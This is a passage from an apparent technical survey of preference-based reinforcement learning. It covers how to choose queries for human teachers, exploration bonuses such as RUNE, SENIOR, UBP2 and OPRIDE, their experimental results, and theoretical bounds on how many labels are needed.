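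Any schedule is harder to keep with human teachers. In the 2018 experiments, the simulated teacher answered after every 100,000 steps, while people labelled clips about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps. Christiano and colleagues attribute irregular progress on the Hopper robot to one contractor who departed from the usual schedule. They also suspect that uneven labelling concentrated the Atari labels on a narrow range of situations. If simulation takes little compute, it makes sense to pause training when the teacher is away.

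### Pairs that people can answer

Clips from one policy at one point in training often look alike, so queries about recent behaviour can be hard to answer. *S-EPOA* (2024) tested this by having people watch pairs of clips and pick the one that better followed an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the less often people's answers matched that reward. According to the paper, the problem can be particularly severe when a program favours "informative" pairs.

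Labels on close pairs quickly lose information as people make more mistakes. An answer can carry at most 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate, 0.19 at 25%, and only 0.03 at 40%. It would take about 18 answers at a 40% error rate to provide as much information as one at 10%.

In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues included a simulated teacher that samples its answers from the Bradley-Terry model, so most of its mistakes are on close pairs. PEBBLE and Preference PPO often performed poorly with this teacher and with one that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time on any pair.

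Pairs in which both clips are bad cause a different problem. The teacher can usually say which of two failures is less bad, but the answer may not help the agent succeed. Another of B-Pref's simulated teachers discards a query if neither clip earns more than a minimum reward. On Quadruped, this teacher was more useful than one that answered every query correctly. A human teacher, however, has to watch a pair before discarding it. If a teacher spends 4 seconds on each pair and skips a third of them, 100 labels take 10 minutes instead of less than 7.

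Ideally, the program would leave out such pairs before anyone sees them. *DAPPER* (2025) compares behaviour from different policies and favours pairs that people should be able to tell apart. To find out what people can distinguish, the researchers set a target posture for a robot and asked participants which of two policies came closer to it. They recorded how often participants could not tell, and how often they chose correctly when they could, depending on how similar the policies were. They used the results to set three thresholds for simulated teachers, at differences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and then counted how many queries, up to 2,000, an agent needed to come within 0.02 of the target. This test is more realistic than one with a teacher who notices every difference. *SENIOR* (2025) also selects pairs that are easy to compare, using differences in the robot's motion.

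Better instructions can make some hard pairs answerable without a new algorithm. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge the Hopper first by how far it moved to the right and, if that was roughly equal, by how high its centre was. The agent also learns this tiebreaker, so it should describe something the developer wants. The clips must also show whatever the teacher has to judge. The standard robot tasks penalise large forces at the joints, which a video doesn't show, and Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty from the true reward.

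### Signs that the queries have gone stale

Some of these checks need only the program's records. The most direct one compares the log-likelihood of each batch of chosen clips with that of clips from the latest episode. Other checks require someone to watch a few complete episodes, which can reveal a loophole that is invisible in clips of a second or two.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to change |
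|---|---|---|
| The chosen clips have a much lower log-likelihood than the latest episode | The queries come from old experience | Choose pairs only from the last ten or so episodes |
| Predicted reward keeps rising, but complete episodes look no better | The agent has found behaviour that no label covers | Pause training, label clips of that behaviour, and recompute the stored rewards before resuming |
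| Progress stops soon after the last label | The schedule used up the budget too early | Keep about a quarter of the labels for the second half of training |
| The value function expects far more reward than the reward model then gives | Overestimation, perhaps from narrow early labels | Reset the value function and the reward model, and refit the reward model to all the labels |
| The teacher skips more pairs as training goes on | Recent clips have become too similar | Use a slightly longer window, add clips from a second policy, or give the teacher a tiebreaker |

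## Exploring to find behaviour worth asking about

If a robot never touches the door handle, queries can't show the teacher an open door, however the pairs are chosen. Practice before the first label helps, but it ends when labelling begins. Exploration during training keeps changing what the agent does, so queries can include new behaviour at any stage.

Most of the systems described so far explore during training only by choosing actions partly at random, regardless of the labels. The methods in this section use the labels, or the gaps in them, to decide where the agent should go next.

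### A bonus for uncertain rewards

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called RUNE. It pays the agent extra for reaching states on which its reward models disagree:

total reward = ensemble mean + β × ensemble standard deviation

Clips recorded in such states should make informative queries. Suppose three reward models score two states like this:

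| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain state | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.245 |
| Familiar state | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.041 |

Without a bonus, the agent prefers the familiar state. The uncertain state's total, 0.50 + 0.245β, equals the familiar state's total, 0.60 + 0.041β, when β is about 0.49.

Liang and colleagues start β at 0.05. With that value, the two states score 0.512 and 0.602, and the agent still chooses the familiar one. Their reward models output values between −1 and 1, so the standard deviation of three models is at most 0.94 and the bonus is at most 0.047 per step. A bonus this small changes the agent's choice only when the predicted rewards are nearly equal. It probably matters most early on, when the reward models still predict similar rewards for many states.

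The weight also shrinks during training. At step t it is 0.05 × (1 − ρ)^t, and Liang and colleagues tried values of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001 for ρ, which halve the weight roughly every 700, 7,000 and 70,000 steps respectively. Even with the slowest decay, less than 1% of the initial weight remains after 500,000 steps. The standard deviation also falls as labels accumulate, so late in training the agent pursues predicted reward almost exclusively.

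RUNE adds very little computation to PEBBLE. PEBBLE already has an ensemble and already recomputes the rewards in its replay buffer after each update, so RUNE only has to store a second number for every step.

#### Results on robot arm tasks

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE for six Meta-World tasks and to Preference PPO for a seventh, in which the task was to press a button. An error-free simulated teacher gave the labels. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the success rate at the end of training across five runs.

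| Task | Full budget | No bonus, full budget | RUNE, full budget | RUNE, half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.90 ± 0.14 |
| Opening a drawer | 10,000 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Unlocking a door | 5,000 | 0.66 ± 0.42 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Opening a door | 4,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 | 1.00 ± 0 |
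| Closing a window | 1,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 1.00 ± 0 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Pressing a button | 20,000 | 0.46 ± 0.20 | 0.64 ± 0.18 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

No single row is strong evidence. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give 0.80 ± 0.40 over five runs, so the whole gain on the sweeping task may come from one failed PEBBLE run. If both methods had a true success rate of 90%, PEBBLE would still succeed in exactly four runs and RUNE in all five about 20% of the time.

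The pattern across tasks is more persuasive. In all seven, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. But part of this may be luck in tuning, because Liang and colleagues tried several decay rates for RUNE and reported the best results, while PEBBLE kept its original settings and had no decay rate to tune.

They tuned three novelty bonuses in the same way, which makes that comparison fairer. One rewarded distance from states already visited, as PEBBLE's pre-training does. Another trained a network to predict the next state and rewarded its errors, and the third rewarded disagreement among five such networks. All three helped PEBBLE learn from less experience on various tasks, but RUNE helped more on every task they compared. This is probably because RUNE stops giving the agent a bonus for visiting an empty corner once the labels have established its value,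 even if the agent has rarely been there.

RUNE had a smaller advantage in later tests by other researchers. In *SENIOR*, which used budgets of 250 or 1,000 labels, RUNE raised PEBBLE's average success on six tasks from 53% to 60%. Success rose from 20% to 60% on opening a window but fell from 82% to 54% on locking a door. A map of the robot's movements during the locking task showed no particular exploration around the lock. The reward models can be uncertain about many places that have nothing to do with the task, and RUNE rewards the robot for visiting any of them.

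### Steering exploration towards preferred regions

SENIOR is designed to keep exploration near the places that matter to the teacher. It also chooses pairs that should be easy to compare. Both parts use the position of the robot's gripper.

The program chooses pairs as follows:

1. It draws random pairs from the replay buffer and estimates how tightly the gripper positions in each clip bunch together. The method, kernel density estimation, places a small bell curve on every position and adds the curves up. If the gripper stays still for a 50-step clip, all 50 curves coincide, and the density is 50 times what it would be for positions far apart.
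2. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the lowest total density, which are the ones with the most movement.
3. It finds the main line of movement in each clip by principal component analysis, and shows the teacher the pairs whose lines differ most in direction.

Selecting by uncertainty can produce queries in which the arm barely moves, so the motion score filters these out. The direction score uses principal component analysis, which finds the line the gripper travelled along but not which way it went. Two clips of the same movement can therefore count as opposites if the calculation happens to give their lines opposite signs, and the published formula does not correct for this.

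For exploration, the program compares two densities at each gripper position:

ratio = density in the labelled data / density of the agent's visits

SENIOR rescales the ratios to run from 0 to 1 and adds them to the predicted reward, with a decaying weight that starts at 0.1. Suppose the area around a lock has a density of 4 in the labelled data and 1 in the agent's visits, a ratio of 4, while a corner of the table has densities of 1 and 5, a ratio of 0.2. If these are the highest and lowest ratios, the bonus before weighting is 1 around the lock and 0 in the corner. As the agent spends more time at the lock, the visit density there rises and the bonus falls. By 200,000 steps, SENIOR's agent was concentrating its exploration around the lock.

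#### Simulated tasks

The experiments added SENIOR and RUNE to PEBBLE and to Meta-Reward-Net (MRN), a 2022 method that also adjusts the reward model according to how well the value function predicts the labels. These are the success rates after a million steps, averaged over five runs with a simulated teacher:

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE + RUNE | PEBBLE + SENIOR | QPA | MRN | MRN + RUNE | MRN + SENIOR |
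|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a door | 250 | 82% | 54% | 92% | 90% | 60% | 76% | 98% |
| Closing a window | 250 | 60% | 80% | 98% | 26% | 66% | 80% | 100% |
| Pressing a handle | 250 | 42% | 58% | 94% | 80% | 62% | 76% | 100% |
| Opening a window | 250 | 20% | 60% | 68% | 36% | 44% | 78% | 90% |
| Opening a door | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 38% | 42% | 100% |
| Unlocking a door | 1,000 | 52% | 48% | 84% | 28% | 52% | 66% | 96% |
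| Average | | 53% | 60% | 86% | 53% | 54% | 70% | 97% |

SENIOR improved both base methods on every task, and its average gains of 33 and 43 points are much larger than RUNE's. QPA, which draws its queries only from recent behaviour, scored no higher than PEBBLE on average. Its advantage on walking and running apparently does not carry over to robot arms.

The developers report at least a fourfold improvement in feedback efficiency, based on tests with 150 to 1,000 labels on two of the tasks. With 250 labels, MRN with SENIOR locked the door almost every time, while the other methods needed at least 1,000. That is a large reduction for that task, but two tasks are limited evidence for a general figure.

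Removing either pair selection or exploration from SENIOR made it worse, though each alone still beat plain MRN. Pair selection mattered most for locking the door, and exploration for pressing the handle. This fits the idea that an agent that already reaches the lock needs better questions, while one that never presses the handle needs to try new behaviour.

In another test, 10% of the labels were wrong, and performance fell when the program chose pairs by motion. No people answered queries in these experiments, so the results do not show that the chosen pairs are easier to judge. When the teacher is an error-free program, the gain from pair selection must come mostly from what the reward model learns from clips with plenty of movement.

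#### Four tasks on a real arm

The researchers also retrained the policies in simulations of four real setups, chose the best run for each method, and transferred it to a physical robot arm. They made 20 attempts at each task:

| Task | MRN + SENIOR | Best result from any other method |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 17 | 11 |
| Closing a door | 20 | 20 |
| Opening a box | 18 | 11 |
| Closing a box | 12 | 7 |

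SENIOR's advantage often appeared only when the policies moved from simulation to the real robot. SENIOR, RUNE and QPA all opened the simulated door every time, but on the real door RUNE succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and QPA in 6. SENIOR's policies apparently cope better with noisy measurements of where objects are. The physical arm did no exploring and needed no labels, so these tests provide little evidence of how much time and effort exploring or labelling would take on a real robot.

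### Planning towards uncertain outcomes

With RUNE, the agent has to stumble on an uncertain state before it can collect the bonus, and the policy then has to learn how to get back there. UBP2 looks for such states in advance. It learns a model of how the environment responds to actions and uses it to imagine the results of different plans:

1. The planner draws 512 candidate sequences of 7 or 11 actions and predicts where each would lead.
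2. It scores every sequence and keeps the best 64.
3. It draws new candidates similar to these and scores them, for six rounds in all.
4. The agent carries out the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again from its new state.

The score of a plan with H steps is

score = sum over steps of γ^t × (R + λ₁ × uncertainty about R + λ₂ × uncertainty about the next state) + γ^H × (V + λ₃ × uncertainty about V)

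R is the predicted reward at a step, and V is the estimated value of everything after the plan ends. The program adjusts the three λ weights during training. A plan can score well because it is expected to earn high reward, because it is uncertain how the teacher would judge it, or because the robot has not learned what would happen. Once the label budget runs out, planning stops and a policy trained alongside it takes over, with no bonus.

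*UBP2* compares this planner with RUNE, MRN and a plain planner with no uncertainty terms on ten Meta-World tasks. Budgets ranged from 500 simulated labels for closing a door or a window to 10,000 for hammering a nail, with 5 to 15 runs per task. Average success over training was 76.1% for UBP2, 62.6% for the plain planner, 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE. The gain over the plain planner was largest on hard tasks, such as opening a drawer (77.7% against 43.7%) and sweeping an object into a hole (36.4% against 1.1%), though RUNE did almost as well on sweeping, at 35.5%.

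These figures include early performance, so they partly reflect how fast each method learned. All methods had the same label budgets, so the comparison shows that UBP2 performed better with a given number of labels and steps, but not how many fewer labels it would need to reach a particular level of skill.

#### Which uncertainty helps

Five-run tests with individual parts removed gave a surprising result:

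| Part removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
| Uncertainty about reward | 75.5% |
| Uncertainty about value | 74.3% |
| Uncertainty about the next state | 69.8% |
| UBP2's rule for choosing pairs | 69.3% |
| All four | 62.6% |

RUNE uses only uncertainty about reward to guide exploration, yet removing it from UBP2 made almost no difference. Success at opening a door even rose from 70.7% to 84.5%. This may be because states the agent has rarely visited have unpredictable consequences and also appear in few labelled clips, so a bonus for one kind of uncertainty may already cover much of the other.

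The rule for choosing pairs is also odd. It scores each pair by adding the average predicted probability that the first clip wins to the standard deviation of the predictions. A pair with predictions of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 scores 0.50 + 0.33, or 0.83. A pair with predictions of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 scores 0.94 and goes to the teacher first, even though its answer carries only about 0.01 bits of information about which model is right. Swapping the two clips also changes the score.

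Nevertheless, this rule beat disagreement and entropy sampling on the difficult tasks where the researchers compared them. Perhaps it works by testing the clips that the reward models rate highest. If all the models rate a clip highly and the teacher rejects it, the correction is large and concerns behaviour the agent was about to pursue. Selecting queries by mutual information misses these errors because it detects only those on which the models differ.

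UBP2 did less well when the agent had to learn from images. It matched the plain planner on the two-legged walker and did worse than a method that does not plan on the running cheetah.

### Exploring inside a fixed set of recordings

Sometimes the agent has only a log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. Exploration then means finding the recordings whose comparison would most improve the final policy. Yang and colleagues developed OPRIDE for this setting and tested it with only ten labels per task.

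OPRIDE trains several reward models on the labels so far and a value function on each. It then looks for the pair of clips, A and B, with the largest

difference = |(V₁(A) − V₂(A)) − (V₁(B) − V₂(B))|

where V₁ and V₂ are two of the value functions. Suppose they rate three clips like this:

| | V₁ | V₂ | V₁ − V₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Clip B | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Clip C | 9 | 3 | 6 |

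V₁ scores A 5 points above B and V₂ scores B 5 points above A, a difference of 10, so the teacher's answer will be strong evidence against one of them. For A and C the difference is zero, because both functions score C one point above A. The teacher's answer would not help to decide between them, even though they give each clip very different scores.

Values are more useful than immediate rewards here because they include later rewards. Asking about uncertain rewards can waste labels on actions that the best policy never takes.

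OPRIDE also guards against errors in the learned reward. For the 30% of states and actions where the value functions disagree most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7. This shortens the effective horizon for future rewards from about 100 steps to about three, so uncertain predictions of distant rewards have little influence.

#### Results with ten labels

Each Meta-World log contained 1,000 recordings. Of these, 50 came from a noisy version of a program written for the task, and the rest came from a policy that acted randomly 80% of the time. Yang and colleagues report that OPRIDE, using ten simulated labels, scored an average of 65.3 on ten tasks (their individual task scores average 67.3). The best alternative, a 2021 method named Information Directed Reward Learning, scored 57.0, and a method that used disagreement sampling scored 30.4. On six tasks in which a four-legged robot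 walks through a maze, OPRIDE averaged 56.8 and the best alternative averaged 52.8.

The strongest evidence for OPRIDE comes from a test that changed only how queries were chosen. Averaged over its seven tasks, the score was 58 with random queries, 57 with queries chosen by disagreement and 83 with OPRIDE. Most of the gain came from peg insertion, where the score rose from 14 with random queries to 79, and from sweeping, where it rose from 29 to 78. On the hammering task, OPRIDE scored 50 with 10 labels, 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, then hardly improved up to 100.

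Yang and colleagues also trained agents on the same logs with no labels and a reward of zero everywhere. On the pushing task, these agents scored 57.5, against 59.1 for OPRIDE, so nearly all of OPRIDE's score there evidently came from the log and the learning algorithm. On sweeping, they scored only 29, so the ten labels made a real difference.

In a test with human teachers, 15 people each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games, giving up to 750 labels per game. That is far more than ten, but far fewer than the 5,500 that Christiano and colleagues collected in 2017 for agents that had no log to learn from. OPRIDE had the highest score on all five games, including 257 points in Breakout against 154 for the next best method.

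### How exploration goes wrong

#### Chasing noise

A bonus for surprise can trap an agent in front of something random, and therefore always surprising. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a minimal example, in which a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which turns off the machine's display, or keep the display on and watch random colours and digits.

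The agent gets one bit of surprise from the answer about the alarm, and only once. The display supplies one bit at every other step for as long as the agent watches, even though the agent has nothing left to learn about it. The best policy for a surprise bonus therefore never asks about the alarm. The same is true of a bonus for rarely seen observations if the agent collects it for at least 64 steps. These proofs cover only the best-scoring policies, and a learning agent might still come across the answer before it reaches one.

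RUNE should resist a random display, because its bonus depends on disagreement about reward. Once enough labels show that the teacher does not care about the display, the bonus there should vanish. Noisy labels are a bigger threat, because the disagreement can persist where the teacher guesses, and RUNE then rewards the agent for producing more clips that nobody can judge. Liang and colleagues used a teacher that never made mistakes, so their experiments could not reveal this problem. The bonus's weight decays over time, which at least limits how long the problem lasts.

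#### Agreeing on a mistake

Reward models trained on the same labels can also share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse this for language models that grade answers, but the mathematics applies to any ensemble. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part c that all the models share and an independent part u. With J models,

variance of the average's error = variance of c + (variance of u) / J

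expected disagreement = (J − 1) / J × variance of u

If three models' errors have a shared variance of 1 and an independent variance of 0.03, the error of their average has a variance of 1.01, but their disagreement is only 0.02. The models therefore nearly agree even when their average is badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab prove that it is impossible to identify the shared part of the error from the models' scores without an outside check or further assumptions.

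Behaviour that every reward model overrates soon turns up in the clips, where the teacher can correct the error. But if every model underrates a good behaviour, the agent avoids it and earns no bonus for trying it, so the teacher may never get to correct the mistake. A small novelty bonus can help here because it does not depend on the reward models.

Disagreement is also a poor guide before any labels have been collected. *SPEAR* (2026) starts with warm-up rewards that a vision-language model generates for the task, then switches to a reward learned from preferences. The same model also acts as the teacher, and SPEAR favours queries that the model can probably answer.

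Planning also introduces errors from the learned model of the environment. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested an ensemble of five models that predict the movements of a four-legged robot. Their disagreement ranked predictions from reliable to unreliable well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps ahead, but it greatly understated the errors. At 100 steps, the truth lay within one standard deviation of the prediction 4.6% of the time, when it should have been 68%.

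The uncertainty was understated partly because the five models shared most of their network and could disagree only about information that the shared part passed on. OPRIDE's reward models have the same weakness, since they share every layer except the last to save computing time. Understated uncertainty matters less to UBP2 if the shortfall is constant, because larger weights can make up for it. A shortfall that grows as the model predicts further ahead is harder to correct, although UBP2 looks only 7 or 11 steps ahead. Singh studied one robot and one dataset and did not train a policy, so how much this would harm an agent is unknown.

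#### Exploring on a real robot

A bad experiment in simulation only requires a restart. *OHP-RL* (2026) lists the dangers for a real arm as unstable contacts, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures. An uncertainty bonus makes these more likely, because a robot that has avoided hard collisions has little data on them and can earn a bonus for trying one.

Turning the uncertainty bonus into a penalty is not enough to make a robot safe. UBP2 tested this with trained agents by subtracting uncertainty from each plan's score. Success at opening a drawer fell from 77.7% to 30.8%, and at sweeping from 36.4% to 6.4%. The paper suggests that uncertainty may be a useful guide to exploration but a poor measure of risk. A developer therefore needs separate protection, such as hard limits on force and speed, and should explore in simulation as much as possible.

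A person can also stand by and correct the robot. OHP-RL treats each intervention as a preference and trains the policy on it, so interventions that keep the robot safe also provide feedback. On three tasks with a real robot arm, this made learning more efficient and reduced the effort people spent intervening. Someone still has to watch the robot throughout, and any measure of the human effort behind the feedback should include that time.

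## How many queries theory says are needed

The experiments above show how many labels a method used on particular tasks. Theorists study how the number needed grows when the reward function becomes more complicated or the developer wants a better policy. Their results usually leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they are more useful for comparing label budgets than for choosing how many labels to collect.

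### What the bounds measure

In most of these proofs, the agent works in rounds. In each round it runs two policies once, and it may ask the teacher which of the two complete runs was better. The regret after T rounds is

regret = sum over rounds of [V(best) − (V(first) + V(second)) / 2]

where V is a policy's expected total reward. If the best policy earns 10 and the agent runs two policies that earn 6 and 8, the regret for that round is 3. A good algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

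Query complexity is the number of labels the algorithm requests, either over T rounds or until its final policy is within ε of the best one. An agent that behaves erratically throughout training can have very high regret and still end up with an excellent policy. Such behaviour is acceptable in a simulator but not on a robot that works near people.

The proofs usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and energy saved, and that the teacher follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Many also assume that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward function. The learner then needs labels only to estimate the d weights.

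### Optimal design with two features

Statisticians developed optimal experimental design to choose measurements before making them. Suppose a reward depends on two features, and describe each query by x, the difference between the two runs' features. A query with x = (1, 0) compares runs that differ only in the first feature. The information matrix adds up the products of these differences over all queries, and with two features its determinant is

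determinant = (sum of x₁²) × (sum of x₂²) − (sum of x₁x₂)²

| Two queries | Sum of x₁² | Sum of x₂² | Sum of x₁x₂ | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A determinant of 0 means that the weights could change in some direction without affecting any predicted answer. For example, two queries along the first feature give no information about the second feature's weight. If the two features always differ by the same amount, the answers reveal only the sum of their weights. One query along each feature gives a determinant of 1 and makes the reward identifiable, but a teacher who sometimes errs must answer such queries many times before the estimates are accurate.

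D-optimal design chooses the queries that maximize the determinant. With 100 queries, an even split between the features gives a determinant of 50 × 50, or 2,500, while a 90 to 10 split gives 900. The area of the region of plausible weights is proportional to 1 divided by the square root of the determinant, so the even split makes that region 40% smaller. Unlike mutual information, the determinant doesn't depend on predicted answers, and a program can choose a whole batch of queries before the teacher answers any of them.

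### Random exploration with batched design

The agent still has to produce runs that differ in useful ways. It could search for the policy that would look best under the most favourable plausible weights, but this search is intractable in general, even when the agent knows exactly how its environment works. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace the search with a random draw:

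1. The program fits the weights to the labels so far and trains a comparison policy on them.
2. It draws random weights around the estimate, with a wider spread in directions where the labels leave more doubt.
3. It trains a new policy on the drawn weights, runs it and the comparison policy once each, and stores the pair without asking about it.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the determinant, counting the stored pairs as if they had labels, has grown by a set factor. In the experiments, it had to double.
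5. It picks stored pairs one at a time, always taking the one that raises the determinant most. It stops when the determinant reaches the level that labelling every stored pair once would have given.
6. The teacher labels the chosen pairs, and the program returns to step 1.

The random draw encourages exploration because it sometimes gives an uncertain feature a high weight, and the agent then tries behaviour that has a lot of that feature. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T, so later batches tend to be much larger than early ones.

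Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order √(κ × d³ × T), where κ is 1 divided by the variance of the teacher's answer on the most lopsided pair. κ is 4 if all runs are equally good and rises steeply as rewards spread out. A variant that only explores, without trying to perform well during training, comes within ε of the best policy after about κ × d³ / ε² rounds. Halving ε therefore takes four times as many rounds, and doubling the number of features, d, takes eight times as many.

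The proof does not guarantee that step 5 saves any labels, and in the worst case no saving is possible. The evidence for a saving comes from experiments on balancing a pole on a simulated cart. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used a simulated teacher and ten runs per method to compare labelling every pair immediately, labelling every pair in batches, and labelling only the pairs chosen by design. All three methods did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. Choosing pairs by design earned the most reward and used clearly the fewest labels. None of the methods used more than 150 labels, while the agent trained on the true reward read that reward 4.9 million times.

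Balancing a pole is one of the easiest control tasks, though, and none of the versions tested labelled a random subset of pairs of the same size. The saving may have come largely from asking fewer queries and only slightly from the choice of pairs.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give the agent a rule for skipping queries. The agent samples many reward functions that fit the labels so far. For each pair of runs, it computes how much the first run beats the second under each sampled function, then averages how far apart these margins are. It queries the teacher only if the average is above a threshold.

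Suppose three sampled reward functions put the margin at 1.2, 0.4 and −0.5. The pairwise differences are 0.8, 0.9 and 1.7, which average 1.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the program requests a preference. If the margins are 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, the average difference is 0.13 and the program skips the query. Disagreement sampling uses similar predictions to rank pairs, but it always fills its quota of queries, even when no pair is worth asking about.

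A higher threshold saves labels and lets more mistakes stand. Wu and Sun set the threshold to T^(−β), where β runs from 0 to 0.5, and prove that regret then grows as T^(1−β) and the number of labels as T^(2β). For 10,000 rounds, leaving out all other factors, this gives:

| β | Threshold | Regret | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

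Reducing regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many labels because, as in an opinion poll, detecting a difference one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many answers. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from 50% takes on the order of 10,000 answers, while distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 100. If the agent asks too few queries to detect a small difference, it may choose the worse option and lose that difference in every round.

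This trade-off is unavoidable in the worst case. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) gives a matching lower bound: any algorithm that guarantees regret of order T^(1−β) must request on the order of T^(2β) labels on some problem. The bound concerns the hardest problems, in which good choices are only slightly better than bad ones. When one policy is far better than the rest, an algorithm may need many fewer labels.

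Wu and Sun also compare a run of the latest policy with a run of the previous one, to avoid near-identical pairs as the policy settles down. (The planner in *UBP2* has a regret bound of its own.)

### Collecting the runs before asking anything

An agent has to learn both how its environment works and what the teacher wants, but only the second requires labels. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) separates the two completely. Its algorithm, REGIME, first explores without any reward until it can predict where each policy leads. It then picks pairs of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs do not cover, and runs them. The teacher then labels all the pairs in one session, and REGIME fits the reward weights and plans the best policy.

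REGIME needs on the order of κ² × d² / ε² labels, regardless of how many states the environment has. An earlier algorithm asked about every pair it collected and needed (S² × A × d + κ² × d²) / ε² labels, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and reward gaps of at most 1, the S² × A × d term is 40 million and the κ² × d² term is about 2,600, before dividing by ε². REGIME still has to collect experience from the environment, but nobody has to label all of it. The same experience can be reused to learn another reward function that uses the same features.

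Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected every label at the start, but their clips came from an untrained policy. REGIME's runs instead cover every direction in which the reward could vary. A reward learned from them is accurate for any behaviour if it is a weighted sum, but there is no such guarantee for a neural network when behaviour differs from its training data. REGIME's search for the most different pair of policies is also intractable in general, so Wu and Sun used random draws instead, as did Schlaginhaufen and colleagues.

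### Why large reward gaps are costly

The formulas above contain κ because the teacher's answer is least informative when one run is much better than the other. If the better run wins with probability p, the variance of the answer is p × (1 − p). This is also the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve, which is how fast the win rate changes as the reward gap changes.

| Reward gap | Better run wins | Variance of the answer | One upset in every |
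|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 2 comparisons |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 56 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 | 2,982 |

It takes thousands of labels to tell whether a run is 8 or 9 points better than a very poor one, because the poor run is expected to win one in 2,982 comparisons in the first case and one in 8,104 in the second. If the run is instead compared with one that is only 0 or 1 point worse, its win rate is either 50% or 73%, and a few dozen labels are enough to tell which.

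The largest possible reward gap determines κ. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that κ exceeds 22,000 even when rewards range only from −5 to 5. The gap between complete runs can be far larger in a long task with a reward at every step.

One remedy is to ask about single actions. Zhan and colleagues analyse a teacher who says which of two actions is better in a given situation, assuming perfect play afterwards. The relevant gap is then the reward lost through one bad action, which is usually much smaller than the difference in reward between a good run and a terrible one. But the teacher has to know what perfect play would achieve, so this method suits experts, such as chess coaches, better than crowd workers.

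### Moving the opponent up

Comparing each response with a stronger one keeps the reward gaps small without changing the question people are asked. Some language model developers compare a response from the current model with one from the model they started with. As training improves the current model, it wins nearly every time, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, get around this with an algorithm named SE-POPO. It divides training into intervals. In each one, the policy learns to beat a fixed opponent, and the improved policy then becomes the next opponent. Even if the best response is 8 points above the starting model, the policy only needs to win clearly more than half of its comparisons in the first interval, which implies a gain of about a point.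 After about as many intervals as there are points in the reward range, the opponent is good enough that the remaining gaps are small.

SE-POPO also bases its optimism bonus on the chance of beating the opponent, which the labels measure directly. Earlier methods added a bonus for responses that might have a high reward.

The number of labels it needs is of order d × R⁷ / ε², where R is the reward range. This was the first bound for such algorithms that is not exponential in R, but the seventh power is large too. The table compares it with the other bounds for ten features, with all constants left out and before dividing by ε²:

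| Algorithm | Formula | Largest gap 2 | Largest gap 8 | Largest gap 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGIME | κ² × d² | 9,100 | 890 million | 7,900 trillion |
| Random exploration | κ × d³ | 9,500 | 3 million | 8.9 billion |
| SE-POPO | d × R⁷ | 1,300 | 21 million | 2.7 billion |

The comparison is rough because SE-POPO's proof assumes that the win probability, rather than the reward, is linear in known features. It still shows that avoiding the exponential matters most when preferences are extremely lopsided, as with questions that have a single correct answer.

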